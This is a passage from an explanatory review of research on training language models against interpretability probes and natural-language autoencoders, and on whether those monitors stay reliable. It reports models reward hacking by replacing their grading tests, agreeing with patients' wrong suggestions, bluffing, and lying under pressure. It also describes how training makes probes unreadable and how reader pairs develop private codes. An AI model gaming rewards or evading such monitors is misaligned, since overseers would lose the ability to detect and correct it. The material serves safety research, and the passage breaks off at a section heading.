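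By contrast, Monkey P's goal became easier to read as the monkey practised with a fixed decoder. But the monkey's target changed from trial to trial, whereas the model's loss favoured a low score on every prompt, so a low score no longer had to reflect the answer.

### How the labels hold the meaning in place

Suppose a probe gives harmful text a score of 1 and harmless text a score of −1, and an update to the model lowers every score by 2. The model still writes the same harmful answers, but they now score −1, so the frozen probe's loss is zero and provides no further training signal. In the study, the scores of harmful and harmless answers similarly fell together.

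Refitting corrects the error. The labelled harmful texts now score −1 and the labelled harmless ones −3, so the new probe's boundary is at −2. Harmful answers score 1 again and receive a penalty of 2 per token. The model can't make lasting progress by shifting its activations, because the next refit cancels the shift. It can make progress by writing answers that resemble the harmless examples more than the harmful ones.

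The labels belong to the texts, so they stay the same however the activations change. In closed-loop decoder adaptation, by contrast, labeling the data requires knowing or guessing what the user wanted at each moment. The probe's outputs also don't affect its training labels, so its errors don't feed back into its training, as a decoder's can.

The refit can be partial. When the researchers updated the set of 16 probes, they changed only the weights and left the encoder that computes the non-linear features unchanged. Recalibration can fail if a frozen first stage discards the relevant signal, but here the encoder evidently kept enough of it.

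However, if the model starts to write something unlike any of the 1,500 labelled answers, the probe still scores it, with no label to correct the score.

### Answers that are harmless because they are useless

The models trained with updated probes explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Some of their answers offered something benign instead. When asked for a message harassing a gay colleague, for example, the Llama model wrote a friendly one. Other answers appeared to comply but were unusable, such as a program that relied on nonexistent functions.

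A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken. When asked for a plan to post fake customer reviews, a trained Llama model announced a strategy and then counted from 1 to past 60. When asked about hiding income, it repeated the same sentence about the tax system.

Souly and colleagues designed their scale to measure how much an answer would help someone do harm, so an incoherent answer scores 0, just like a refusal. That is sensible for measuring danger, but a score of 0.01 doesn't show that the model has learned to handle harmful requests well. The loss didn't require that either, only activations on the harmless side of a boundary, which incoherent text can produce. The labelled dataset probably contains little incoherent text, so how the probe classifies it would be largely a matter of chance.

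The damage seems mostly confined to harmful requests. On 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, none of the trained models refused more than 6%, even counting partial refusals. But the average over three tests can hide a decline in one. Mistral's score for following instructions fell from 0.45 to 0.39 with the updated linear probe, while its mathematics score rose from 0.39 to 0.43. Each of those tests had only 100 questions, so both changes could be noise.

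### More honest answers under pressure

The honesty results look better, and the answers stayed coherent. The researchers measured honesty with a test from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). The tester first asks the model a factual question several times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. Another prompt then gives the model a reason to say something else. If its answer to that prompt contradicts its belief, the answer counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies.

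Qwen3-14B started at 0.47. After training against continuously updated probes, it reached 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, 0.70 with the non-linear set of 16, and 0.75 with a linear set. Its average performance on the three general tests stayed close to the original model's. In one example, a user demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model invents whistleblowers and suppressed records, even though it says the dinosaur was real when asked directly. The trained model objects that the dinosaur was real and lists fossil evidence.

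These figures are probably somewhat too high. The researchers tested on 100 prompts, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.05, and they used the same prompts to pick the best step of each run. Ren and colleagues also don't count an evasive answer as a lie, so a model can raise its score by dodging the question. The study's published examples show the model stating the truth, but there are only a few of them.

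It is unclear why honesty training left the text intact and harmlessness training did not. The two experiments used different models and data, and their probes read different numbers of layers. The contrast between the labelled examples may also matter, if honest and dishonest answers differ mainly in a few claims.

### What the fresh probes were asked to read

After training, the researchers fitted fresh linear probes on the selected models. In models trained against updated probes, the fresh probes still detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 in the original models. They detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The researchers conclude that training against a probe does not necessarily prevent later monitoring.

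Updating the probes doesn't explain this, because harmfulness was just as readable after training against frozen ones. For each model and type of probe, the two regimes gave AUROC values within 0.01 of each other. Fresh probes could recognise harmful text about equally well in the models that kept giving harmful answers and the ones that largely stopped, so their accuracy is little guide to how often a model would write such text.

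The test also used text that the trained model hadn't written, namely 250 held-out examples of each class from the dataset on which the researchers had fitted the probe. This shows that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless answers when it reads them, but a monitor has to recognise harmful answers as the model writes them. The models trained against frozen probes would be well suited to testing this, because they still produce plenty of harmful answers.

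Fresh probes scored higher on three other datasets of harmful and harmless examples than on the original dataset, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00. One of the three was unrelated to the training or the evaluation. Scores on the original dataset may be lower because crowdworkers disagreed about the labels, which limits how well any probe can match them.

For honesty, though, fresh probes did much worse on answers from the MASK test itself, reaching only 0.72 after training with the linear probe and 0.69 after training with the set of 16. Training wasn't the main cause, since the figure for the original model was only 0.73. The probe learned from lies a model tells when instructed to deceive, and it recognised other kinds less well. Training with such probes still made the model more honest on MASK, so the improvement in honesty carried over to the test better than the probe's ability to detect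 lies.

Small differences in AUROC can also matter in use. If the scores for harmful and harmless answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 1% of harmless answers catches about 25% of harmful ones at an AUROC of 0.88 and about 20% at 0.85.

Whether a property is "still monitorable" depends on what may change in the monitor. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish five levels:

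1. The original probe still works.
2. A new linear probe works at the same layer.
3. A new non-linear probe works at the same layer.
4. A probe works at some other layer.
5. A separate model can judge the input or output.

The main figures in the Zurich and Tübingen study are the best results across all layers, so they establish only the fourth level. Results for individual layers also support the second, because harmfulness stayed linearly readable at most of them. But the study's monitoring tests all used fresh probes, so they don't show whether a team could still rely on its original probe. The updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training, which suggests the old probe may have failed but doesn't prove it.

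The largest model had 14 billion parameters and training was short. The researchers themselves leave open what would happen with stronger optimisation.

### How the training objective affected the original probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did test the original probe. They asked Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, to respond to toxic online comments. A text classifier labelled the responses, and Wehner and Fritz fitted each probe on 500 examples, using the average activation over each response.

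They then used the probes in two ways. In the first, the original model wrote five responses to each comment, and the probe picked the least toxic one, y⁺, and the most toxic one, y⁻. The model trained on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimises

−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]).

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a response, π₀ is the probability under the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The probe doesn't appear in the formula because it was used earlier, to choose the pairs.

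In the second method, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while paying a penalty for the toxicity that a frozen probe detected:

L = L_imitation + λ·p(h)

where p(h) is the probe's estimate that the activation h is toxic. Here the gradient does pass through the probe, so training changes the activations directly.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, original probes | AUROC, probes never used in training | AUROC, retrained probes |
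|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs chosen by the text classifier | 11% | Not applicable | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

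DPO with one probe cut toxic responses from 23% to 14%, and that probe stayed accurate. The direct penalty made little difference to the toxic response rate, which was 35% with it and 38% without it. The original probe's AUROC was 0.942 with the penalty, compared with 0.974 without it. A retrained probe scored 0.973, so the model still contained the information, and refitting recovered essentially all of the difference.

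Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features that separate good responses from bad ones. A simpler possible explanation is that, in DPO, the probe scored only the original model's activations, for which it had been fitted, and nothing rewarded the model for changing how it encoded a given response. Fel and colleagues similarly found that their original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score.

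Neither account easily explains the first row, where the probe played no part in training but detection was worst. That result may be partly noise. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on 100 responses, of which 11 were toxic in that row. If the AUROC values were computed from similar numbers of toxic and non-toxic responses, 0.866 has a standard error of about 0.07, as large as its distance from the 0.938 in the second row. The retrained probes in the second row also scored worse than the original probe. The original is a linear probe on the same layer, so a good enough refit should at least match it.

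Wehner and Fritz believe that the penalty mostly lowered all the scores while preserving their order, so moving the threshold would restore much of the accuracy. This may well explain the lower accuracy at a fixed threshold, but it can't explain the lower AUROC, because a uniform shift in scores doesn't change AUROC.

Thresholds can also fail when nobody trains against the probe. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, used reinforcement learning on logic problems in which a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given rules. They rewarded models for claiming without proof that it did, and ten of the models learned to bluff in this way. A probe fitted before training still separated the true cases from the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99, but with its old threshold it classed 55% to 98% of the false cases as true. So if a frozen probe starts to make such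 errors after training, that is not by itself evidence that the model was trained against the probe.

### Letting the original model do the reading

The alternative to refitting a probe as the model's activations change is to use activations that can't change. Fel and colleagues returned to the harmlessness experiment from Zurich and Tübingen and kept a frozen copy of the model from before training. They ran the trained model's outputs through this copy and computed the reward using a fixed direction in its activations, from the average harmless example to the average harmful one. At the same level of general performance, this produced less harmful models than the continuously updated probes they tested, and the trained models remained easier to monitor.

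When the probe reads a frozen copy of the original model, the labels and coordinates stay fixed, so the trained model can change its score only by writing something different. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the frozen copy, because the training method also changed, from a gradient through the probe to reinforcement learning. The copy also processes only the text, so the probe can measure how the original model would represent an answer, but not what the trained model represented while writing it. Probes are attractive for catching dishonesty that doesn't show in the words because they can read the representations of the model doing the writing.

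## Probe scores used as rewards, and the dispute over training on internals

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has used probe scores as rewards and had the probes read a frozen copy of the model, as Fel and colleagues did. A group that includes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has used probe scores as rewards without the frozen copy. The original probe held up much better in Goodfire's experiment than in that group's.

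### How a reward differs from a loss

When a probe's score s = w·h + b is part of the loss, each training step uses the gradient

∇s = w·∇h,

where ∇ stands for the derivative with respect to the model's weights. This gradient shows how to adjust every weight so that the same text gets a lower score.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers y to a prompt and each one receives a reward. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage A, which is how far its reward lies above or below the average for that prompt, and then moves the weights along

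the average of A(y)·∇ log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the model gives to answer y. The probe's score enters only through A, which the algorithm treats as a fixed number, so no gradient flows through the probe, just as none flowed through the dictionary in SAEPO. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review on the forum LessWrong, credits the full proof to *The Obfuscation Atlas* by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026).

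Suppose two answers have probe scores of 2 and 0, and the reward subtracts the score. Measured against the average reward, their advantages are −1 and +1. If the model's activations shift so that both scores fall by 2, the advantages don't change, although a shift like this brought the loss to zero in the Zurich and Tübingen experiments. The shift would matter if the penalty applied only to scores above a threshold, because both scores might then fall below it.

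The reward can still change activations as a side effect. Steven Byrnes (2026) points out in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* that if a model happens to misbehave in a way that doesn't trigger the probe, the reward will also make it do so more often.

Blocking the gradient doesn't guarantee a good result either. In their Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found that a linear probe could identify a small model's correct arithmetic solutions almost perfectly. When they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed.

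### Goodfire's rewards for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Checking such statements usually takes a stronger model with web search, which is expensive to run on every answer during training. The team instead ran these checks once to label examples, then fitted probes that predict the labels from a model's activations.

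The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the questions came from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels. The pipeline has four steps:

1. One probe finds the parts of an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. Another estimates whether each claim is false.
3. If a claim looks false, the pipeline asks the model, in a separate context, to maintain, retract or correct it.
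4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. These scores supply the reward.

The pipeline multiplies the probe's score by two ratings from the original model, one for how legible the text is and one for whether it is on topic. Incoherent text therefore gets a low reward. The loss in the Zurich and Tübingen study had no such safeguard on harmful prompts.

After 360 training steps, the full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from successful corrections and retractions. The remaining 35 came from inserting these corrections and retractions into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. According to Goodfire's summary of *Features as Rewards*, inserting the untrained model's own corrections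 already gave a 24.9-point reduction through this last effect.

The 58% figure also depends on generating 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and using the probes to choose one. It therefore measures how the model and its probes perform together, and is weaker evidence about what the model learned from the reward.

Without inserted corrections, the trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original, so it didn't improve simply by claiming less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, whereas they spent about $3,800 using the probes.

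One weakness is that Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, using the same prompts and tools. If the probes learned Gemini's mistakes and the model learned to score well on the probes, the evaluation could count those mistakes as improvements. The team audited examples by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### What the frozen copy protects

During training, the reward depends on p(h₀(y)), where p is the probe and h₀(y) is the original model's activation for text y. As in Fel and colleagues' experiment, the trained model can change this score only by changing the text.

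The trained model can still learn to write text that the probe misjudges. Suppose a probe gives its highest score to 5% of wrong corrections. If the model samples 32 independent wrong corrections, the chance that at least one gets the highest score is

1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%.

The highest-scoring candidate would then usually be one that the probe scored wrongly. Reinforcement learning can also favour such errors, because it makes high-scoring text more common.

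This problem doesn't seem to have dominated in Goodfire's experiment. The share of responses that Gemini judged successful kept rising as the number of candidates increased to 256. But these candidates came from the untrained model, so the test doesn't cover text that training had already shaped to suit the probe. Prasad and colleagues say that learning the desired behaviour was easier than evading the probe for their task, and that more optimisation might change this.

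They also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model's activations. Choosing among 32 candidates with these activations gave essentially the same success rates as with the frozen copy's. This is encouraging, but it comes from one training run and mainly tests whether the probes rank candidates correctly. Earlier experiments with updated models showed that a probe can still rank correctly after its threshold stops working.

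The training also gave the model no reward for changing its activations, since the probes never read them. So the result suggests that ordinary drift was small in this case, but it provides little evidence about what happens when the reward depends on the activations of the model being trained.

### Rewards from the model's own activations

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied that harder case in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B in three environments, each with a loophole that allowed reward hacking, meaning the model could earn a reward without doing the task as intended.

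| Environment | Intended task | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve a programming problem | The model can replace the tests that grade its solution |
| Medical chat | Give advice consistent with a physician's answer | Agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half the reward |
| Biography | Write a detailed and accurate paragraph | Extra detail can earn more than the resulting errors cost |

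Every experiment used ten random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training examples. The first experiments in the coding environment used a probe fitted on other datasets and subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the probe's score crossed a threshold. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

A probe's readings can fall during training because the model writes different text or because it encodes the same text differently. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues gave the trained model's text to the original model as well. If y is an answer from before training and y′ is one from after it, then

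text effect = p(h_original(y′)) − p(h_original(y))

representation drift = p(h_trained(y′)) − p(h_original(y′)).

The total change in the probe's reading is the change due to the text plus the change due to how the trained model encodes it. For example, suppose a hacked solution scored 0.90 before training, and the new solution scores 0.60 on the original model's activations and 0.36 on the trained model's. The reading has fallen by 0.54, of which 0.30 comes from the text and 0.24 from the encoding. With Goodfire's frozen copy, the change due to encoding is always zero.

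Representation drift is a difference between two readings, whatever caused it. It can therefore include changes that the reward encouraged, which the narrower sense of drift used so far excludes.

Wong and colleagues also fitted an in-domain probe, using answers from the first three training runs without a monitor. They then repeated those three runs with the probe in the reward, and used it in seven runs with new seeds. These are the average values of representation drift, all from the coding environment:

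| Probe | Training runs | Representation drift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on other datasets | Ordinary runs | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| In-domain | Same seeds that supplied its data | 0.0 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| In-domain | New seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |

The in-domain probe suppressed reward hacking on both old and new seeds, but on new seeds its readings of the same text fell by about a third of its 0-to-1 scale. A team that checked only behaviour would have judged these runs successful and might have kept using the probe.

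Wong and colleagues conclude that a probe must be extremely specific to a training run to prevent this kind of change. That may be true, but only three runs support the value of 0.0. The in-domain experiments also used easier problems, so their results aren't strictly comparable with those of the ordinary probe.

Representation drift doesn't show how much information the probe has lost. A new threshold would be enough to correct the probe if the scores of honest and hacked solutions had fallen equally, but not if only the scores of hacked solutions had fallen.

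### Whether the penalty causes the change

Wong and colleagues argue that a penalty in the reward is enough to teach a model to change its activations, even without a gradient through the probe. Representation drift was more negative under stronger penalties, but the correlation was weak (−0.24, or about 6% of the variance).

Another comparison supports their view more strongly. In some runs, they dropped flagged answers from the training data instead of penalising them. Some of these runs still ended in reward hacking, but none showed representation drift, so learning to hack doesn't inevitably change the readings. However, the hacks that passed this filter already had low scores, which left less room for the scores to fall.

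In *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Taufeeque and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They reported that representations also drifted in reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward, and that adding a probe penalty didn't increase the drift.

Differences between the tasks might explain the disagreement. The review suggests that a penalty may put more pressure on activations when honest answers are hard to find. It cites *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025), where the reward explicitly favoured harmful answers that a probe failed to detect, so no honest answer could earn a high reward. About 30% of the fall in detection remained when the researchers compared the original and trained models on identical text. Gupta and Jenner found that probes that pool information across tokens were robust to this training, but Wong and colleagues used a probe of that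 general kind and its readings still changed.

Wong and colleagues tested how problem difficulty affected reward hacking, but not how it affected representation drift. Without a monitor, all runs on the hardest set of coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest set. Honest solutions earned rewards more often on the easier problems, so the model had less to gain from the loophole.

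### Why accuracy before training is a poor guide

Wong and colleagues tested how much a monitor's accuracy matters by building simulated monitors from the true labels and randomly flipping labels to reduce accuracy to 90%, 70% or 50%. The 90% and 70% monitors suppressed hacking and improved performance at least as well as real probes and language-model judges of the same or higher accuracy.

The rewards help explain this. In the coding environment, a solution earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed the tests. A successful hack earned the full 3.5. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, the expected reward for hacking is

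3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

The model solved about 35% of problems honestly when hacking began to spread. An honest attempt would therefore earn

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

on average, including the penalties for false alarms. Honesty pays better, and the model can't improve the odds of a hack by changing its wording, because the errors are random.

Now suppose a real monitor also catches 90% of hacks, but it catches every hack of nine kinds and misses every hack of a tenth. A hack of any of the first nine kinds earns 0.5, and a hack of the tenth kind earns 3.5. If training makes the tenth kind dominant, the share of hacks the monitor catches falls from 90% towards zero.

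By the same calculation, honest attempts earn more reward than hacking only if a random monitor is right more than about 82.5% of the time. With a 70% monitor, hacking still earns more (1.4 compared with 0.65), so that monitor compared well with the real monitors partly because they performed badly.

Probes did better in an earlier version of the work. According to the LessWrong review, a penalty from a probe with about 80% accuracy eliminated reward hacking in every run and outperformed a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, though some runs showed signs of evasion. The later results differ, which is a reason not to assume that either ranking holds generally.

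Wong and colleagues reduced hacking in the other two environments by lowering the probes' thresholds, using easier problems and dropping flagged answers instead of penalising them. In medical chat, hacking was 22.4 percentage points lower than with unmonitored training, about the same level as in models trained without the loophole. In biography writing, it was only 9 points lower. The biography probe had caught 68% of bad examples in its training data, but only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during reinforcement learning.

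### When training produced honest models

Training against a detector can also make a model honest, as the title of Cundy and Gleave's *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) indicates. According to the LessWrong review, Taufeeque and colleagues got honest models only when the penalties for triggering the detector and for departing from the original model's word predictions were both strong enough.

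The second penalty works because the original model rarely produces answers that would fool the detector. When both penalties were high enough, all four models in Taufeeque and colleagues' study passed as many tests after training as models with no incentive to hack.

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, stronger penalties generally reduced hacking, but with the heaviest penalty, which was proportional to the probe's score, the model in 40% of runs gave fewer than half as many correct answers as before training. So a strong penalty can make honesty the best strategy in one task and ruin performance in another.

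### The argument over training on internals

The case against using these tools in training predates both sets of experiments. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on what an interpretability technique reveals about how the model produced it. He reasons that developers need that technique to detect misbehaviour, and that training on it teaches the model to defeat it.

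Mowshowitz was responding to an OpenAI study of models' written reasoning. At first, penalising suspicious reasoning improved the models without increasing reward hacking. With more training, the models kept hacking but stopped revealing their intentions in their reasoning. He also warns about indirect selection. For instance, developers who fix only the loopholes a monitor finds may favour hacks it can't find, even though the monitor's score is never part of the reward.

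*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) objects to treating this as a ban on research. All training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason to accept behaviour as a target but rule out internal activity. Internals might also help developers specify things that behaviour can't reveal, such as whether a model acted well only because it detected that it was being watched.

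Nanda is more worried about probes that developers keep refitting during training, because the model might eventually become unreadable to any simple probe. In the short Zurich and Tübingen runs, newly fitted probes still worked after such training. Nanda also says it isn't yet settled whether interpretability tools are reliable enough to serve as a final safety test.

One commenter replied that developers mainly need a detector that played no part in training. If they train against a model's internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they can't use the same internals to tell whether it has really gone. The commenter also expected companies to adopt a useful method unless someone had already shown that it caused concealment, and thought this put the burden of proof the wrong way round.

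Another commenter expected rewards to do more damage than gradients, because a reward might teach the model to evade many probes, while a gradient through one probe might defeat only that probe. Nanda replied that researchers should test this experimentally.

In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), chief scientist Tom McGrath accepts that simple attempts to train against a probe can make the probe useless. He proposes using some interpretability tools for training and keeping others for testing. The training tools would have to take little compute, while the testing tools could be slow and thorough because developers would need them only before releasing a model. He acknowledges that many current tools share assumptions about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two groups can be.

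Wong and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about that plan. They trained models against one language-model judge and then tested three other judges not used in training. In the three runs they checked, the original judge's accuracy fell by 43% and the other judges' by 30% to 34%. Keeping a monitor out of training is therefore not enough if it shares the weaknesses of the one used in training. But these judges read the model's answers, not its activations, so the results don't establish that different interpretability tools would fail together.

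The LessWrong review defends some training on internals, provided that developers keep validation measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on. This condition is stricter than keeping another probe out of training, because researchers would have to test whether the measures fail on the same examples and whether training against one makes the others worse.

The experiments also contradict the broadest form of Mowshowitz's prediction. Goodfire's reward probes remained useful after training, and Taufeeque and colleagues found conditions that produced honest models. But Mowshowitz's concern was justified for the in-domain probe on new seeds, where hacking stayed low while the probe's readings changed. These results don't settle who should bear the burden of proof, because that depends on how much risk developers should accept.

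The safest design also conflicts with Nanda's reason for using internals. A frozen copy reads only the finished text, so two models that write the same honest answer get the same reward, even if one values honesty and the other expects a test. To distinguish their reasons, a probe would have to read the models themselves, and Wong and colleagues found representation drift in that setup.

Byrnes agrees with Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models on interpretability tools, but thinks a different design might avoid the problem. In his account of the human brain, beliefs and desires are stored in different places and learned in different ways. For example, a belief that a distant friend is suffering can trigger a negative reward, which changes what a person wants without directly changing the belief.

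An AI system built this way could keep learning about the world while the reward adjusted only its desires. A probe could then read its current beliefs without the reward directly altering them. In a reply to Byrnes, one commenter proposed having the reward update only the weights responsible for a language model's desires, but noted that such separate weights may not exist.

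## Text readers that develop private codes, and models trained to stay readable

The dispute over training on internals is about what happens to a readout when developers train the model. A readout can also lose its meaning when developers train it and leave the model unchanged. This is a risk for natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary English.

### Turning activations into words and back

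Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA consists of two networks that start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads z and produces an estimate ĥ of h. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the English description takes the place of a sparse autoencoder's code.

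Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark a description right or wrong directly. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, gives this as the reason for the second network. If the description is good enough to rebuild the activation, it must contain much of the same information. Training therefore makes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. The reconstructor learns by regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for a smaller error. The usual score is the share of the activations' variance that the rebuilt versions explain. It is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect rebuild, and Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

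This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation.

The resulting descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

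But the descriptions also contained many false claims about the text the model was reading, and further training didn't make them rarer. Broad themes were more reliable than details. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that wasn't in the passage.

### A high score that hardly depends on the details

Dingeto tested how much the rebuild score says about individual claims, using a publicly released NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B. A language model picked out specific claims in the descriptions and changed them one at a time, for instance by replacing one name with another. Dingeto then measured how far each change lowered the score

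r = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor),

where the floor is the average cosine between rebuilt activations and unrelated ones. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The score depended on the gist of the description and very little on any one detail. The original descriptions scored 0.84. When the language model changed 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05 (4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02, and 1.6% by more than 0.10). Paraphrasing a whole description preserved 89% of its score, while masking the content words preserved only 4%.

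The 2% is a lower bound because the test can miss details that the reconstructor uses. Suppose the theme of a passage sets an activation's first coordinate to 10, and a king's name sets the second to 1 or −1. If the description names the wrong king, the reconstructor produces (10, −1) instead of (10, 1), and the cosine falls from 1 to 0.980. That drop is just under 0.02, so the name would count as irrelevant even under the most lenient cutoff, although the reconstructor used it perfectly. In one of Dingeto's own checks, the activations did encode a topic, but the method recovered it only 28% of the time.

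Many of the details were probably missing from the activations, since fresh probes recovered specific facts about a third as accurately as gist. If so, the verbalizer had to guess those details, and the objective hardly penalised wrong guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a weak relation between a claim's truth and the reconstruction score in their NLA. Deleting true claims from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. They concluded that the reconstructor is a poor check on any single claim.

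### How two networks can agree on a false description

A false detail can also be essential to the rebuild. Suppose a verbalizer V describes stories set in a forest or a market correctly, and a reconstructor R rebuilds the activations from its descriptions. Now let S be the operation that swaps the words "forest" and "market". If the verbalizer swaps them when it writes and the reconstructor swaps them back when it reads, the result is

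R(S(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h)).

Every activation comes out exactly as before, so the score is the same, but every description now names the wrong place.

To test whether training produces anything like this, Dingeto built a setting where the truth was known exactly. A small language model learned from 120,000 templated stories, each with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto took the model's activation between the third and fourth details, so it couldn't contain the last two.

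In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" lowered the score by about 0.1, whereas changing "Mia", which was correct, lowered it by 0.01. The largest drop, 0.14, came from changing "paint", an activity that was not in the story. The reconstructor was using these false words as signals for something else in the activation.

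Dingeto calls such wording a private code, without implying that either network intends to deceive. Codes developed in all five runs of ordinary training. For the details that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the rebuild was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share that were true.

Dingeto's training setup may have made codes more likely. The pairs first learned from descriptions of whole stories, including events after the point where the activation was taken. The verbalizer therefore learned to mention an activity and an ending that it had no information about, so those words could carry other information. Anthropic used summaries of only the text before that point.

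Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so a code based on word order or style is unlikely. But translating "market" into French keeps its meaning, so this test could miss the swap in the example. The released Qwen reader shows little sign of such swaps, since its score depended on few specific claims of any kind.

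### Checking the pair from outside

Dingeto's test for private codes replaces the reconstructor with an independent one that never saw the pair's descriptions during training, so it could not have learned their conventions. In the example, it would turn "market" into an activation for a market, and the reconstruction would be poor.

Between 53% and 89% of the claims in the coded positions affected the rebuild with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% did with the independent one. True claims kept their effect, whereas a weaker reconstructor would have made less use of them too. The result was nearly the same when the independent reconstructor had learned from descriptions that were phrased differently and gave details in a different order.

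This matters for recalibration because two parts that adapt to each other can work together perfectly and still be wrong. A person and an adaptive cursor decoder also adjust to each other, but the cursor has to reach a target on the screen, which gives an outside measure of success. An NLA is judged only by how well it reconstructs the activation, and many different descriptions can make that possible. If developers retrain both networks after a model update and the score recovers, they know the networks work together again, but not that the words mean what they meant before. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that developers validate released NLAs with the same quantity they train them to improve.

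A separate reconstructor may not be independent enough. If both reconstructors start from the same Claude-written summaries, they might share the summaries' mistakes. Facts about the world are a better check where they are available. For instance, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses English essays by native speakers of nine different languages, so the researchers know which language a correct description should mention.

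The model's behaviour can also help check whether a description means what it says. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, a description of its activation suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words to match. They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's own activation. At sufficient strength, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the intervention worked only about half the time. If "rabbit" had been a private code for something unrelated, this edit would have been unlikely to make the model end with "mouse".

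Another option is to leave the reader unchanged when the model changes. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to twelve fine-tuned models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The descriptions contained the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A frozen text reader can therefore detect something a model learned after the reader was trained, though it might sometimes guess the word from the hints. The result doesn't show how much more a retrained reader would have found.

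### Training the model to stay readable

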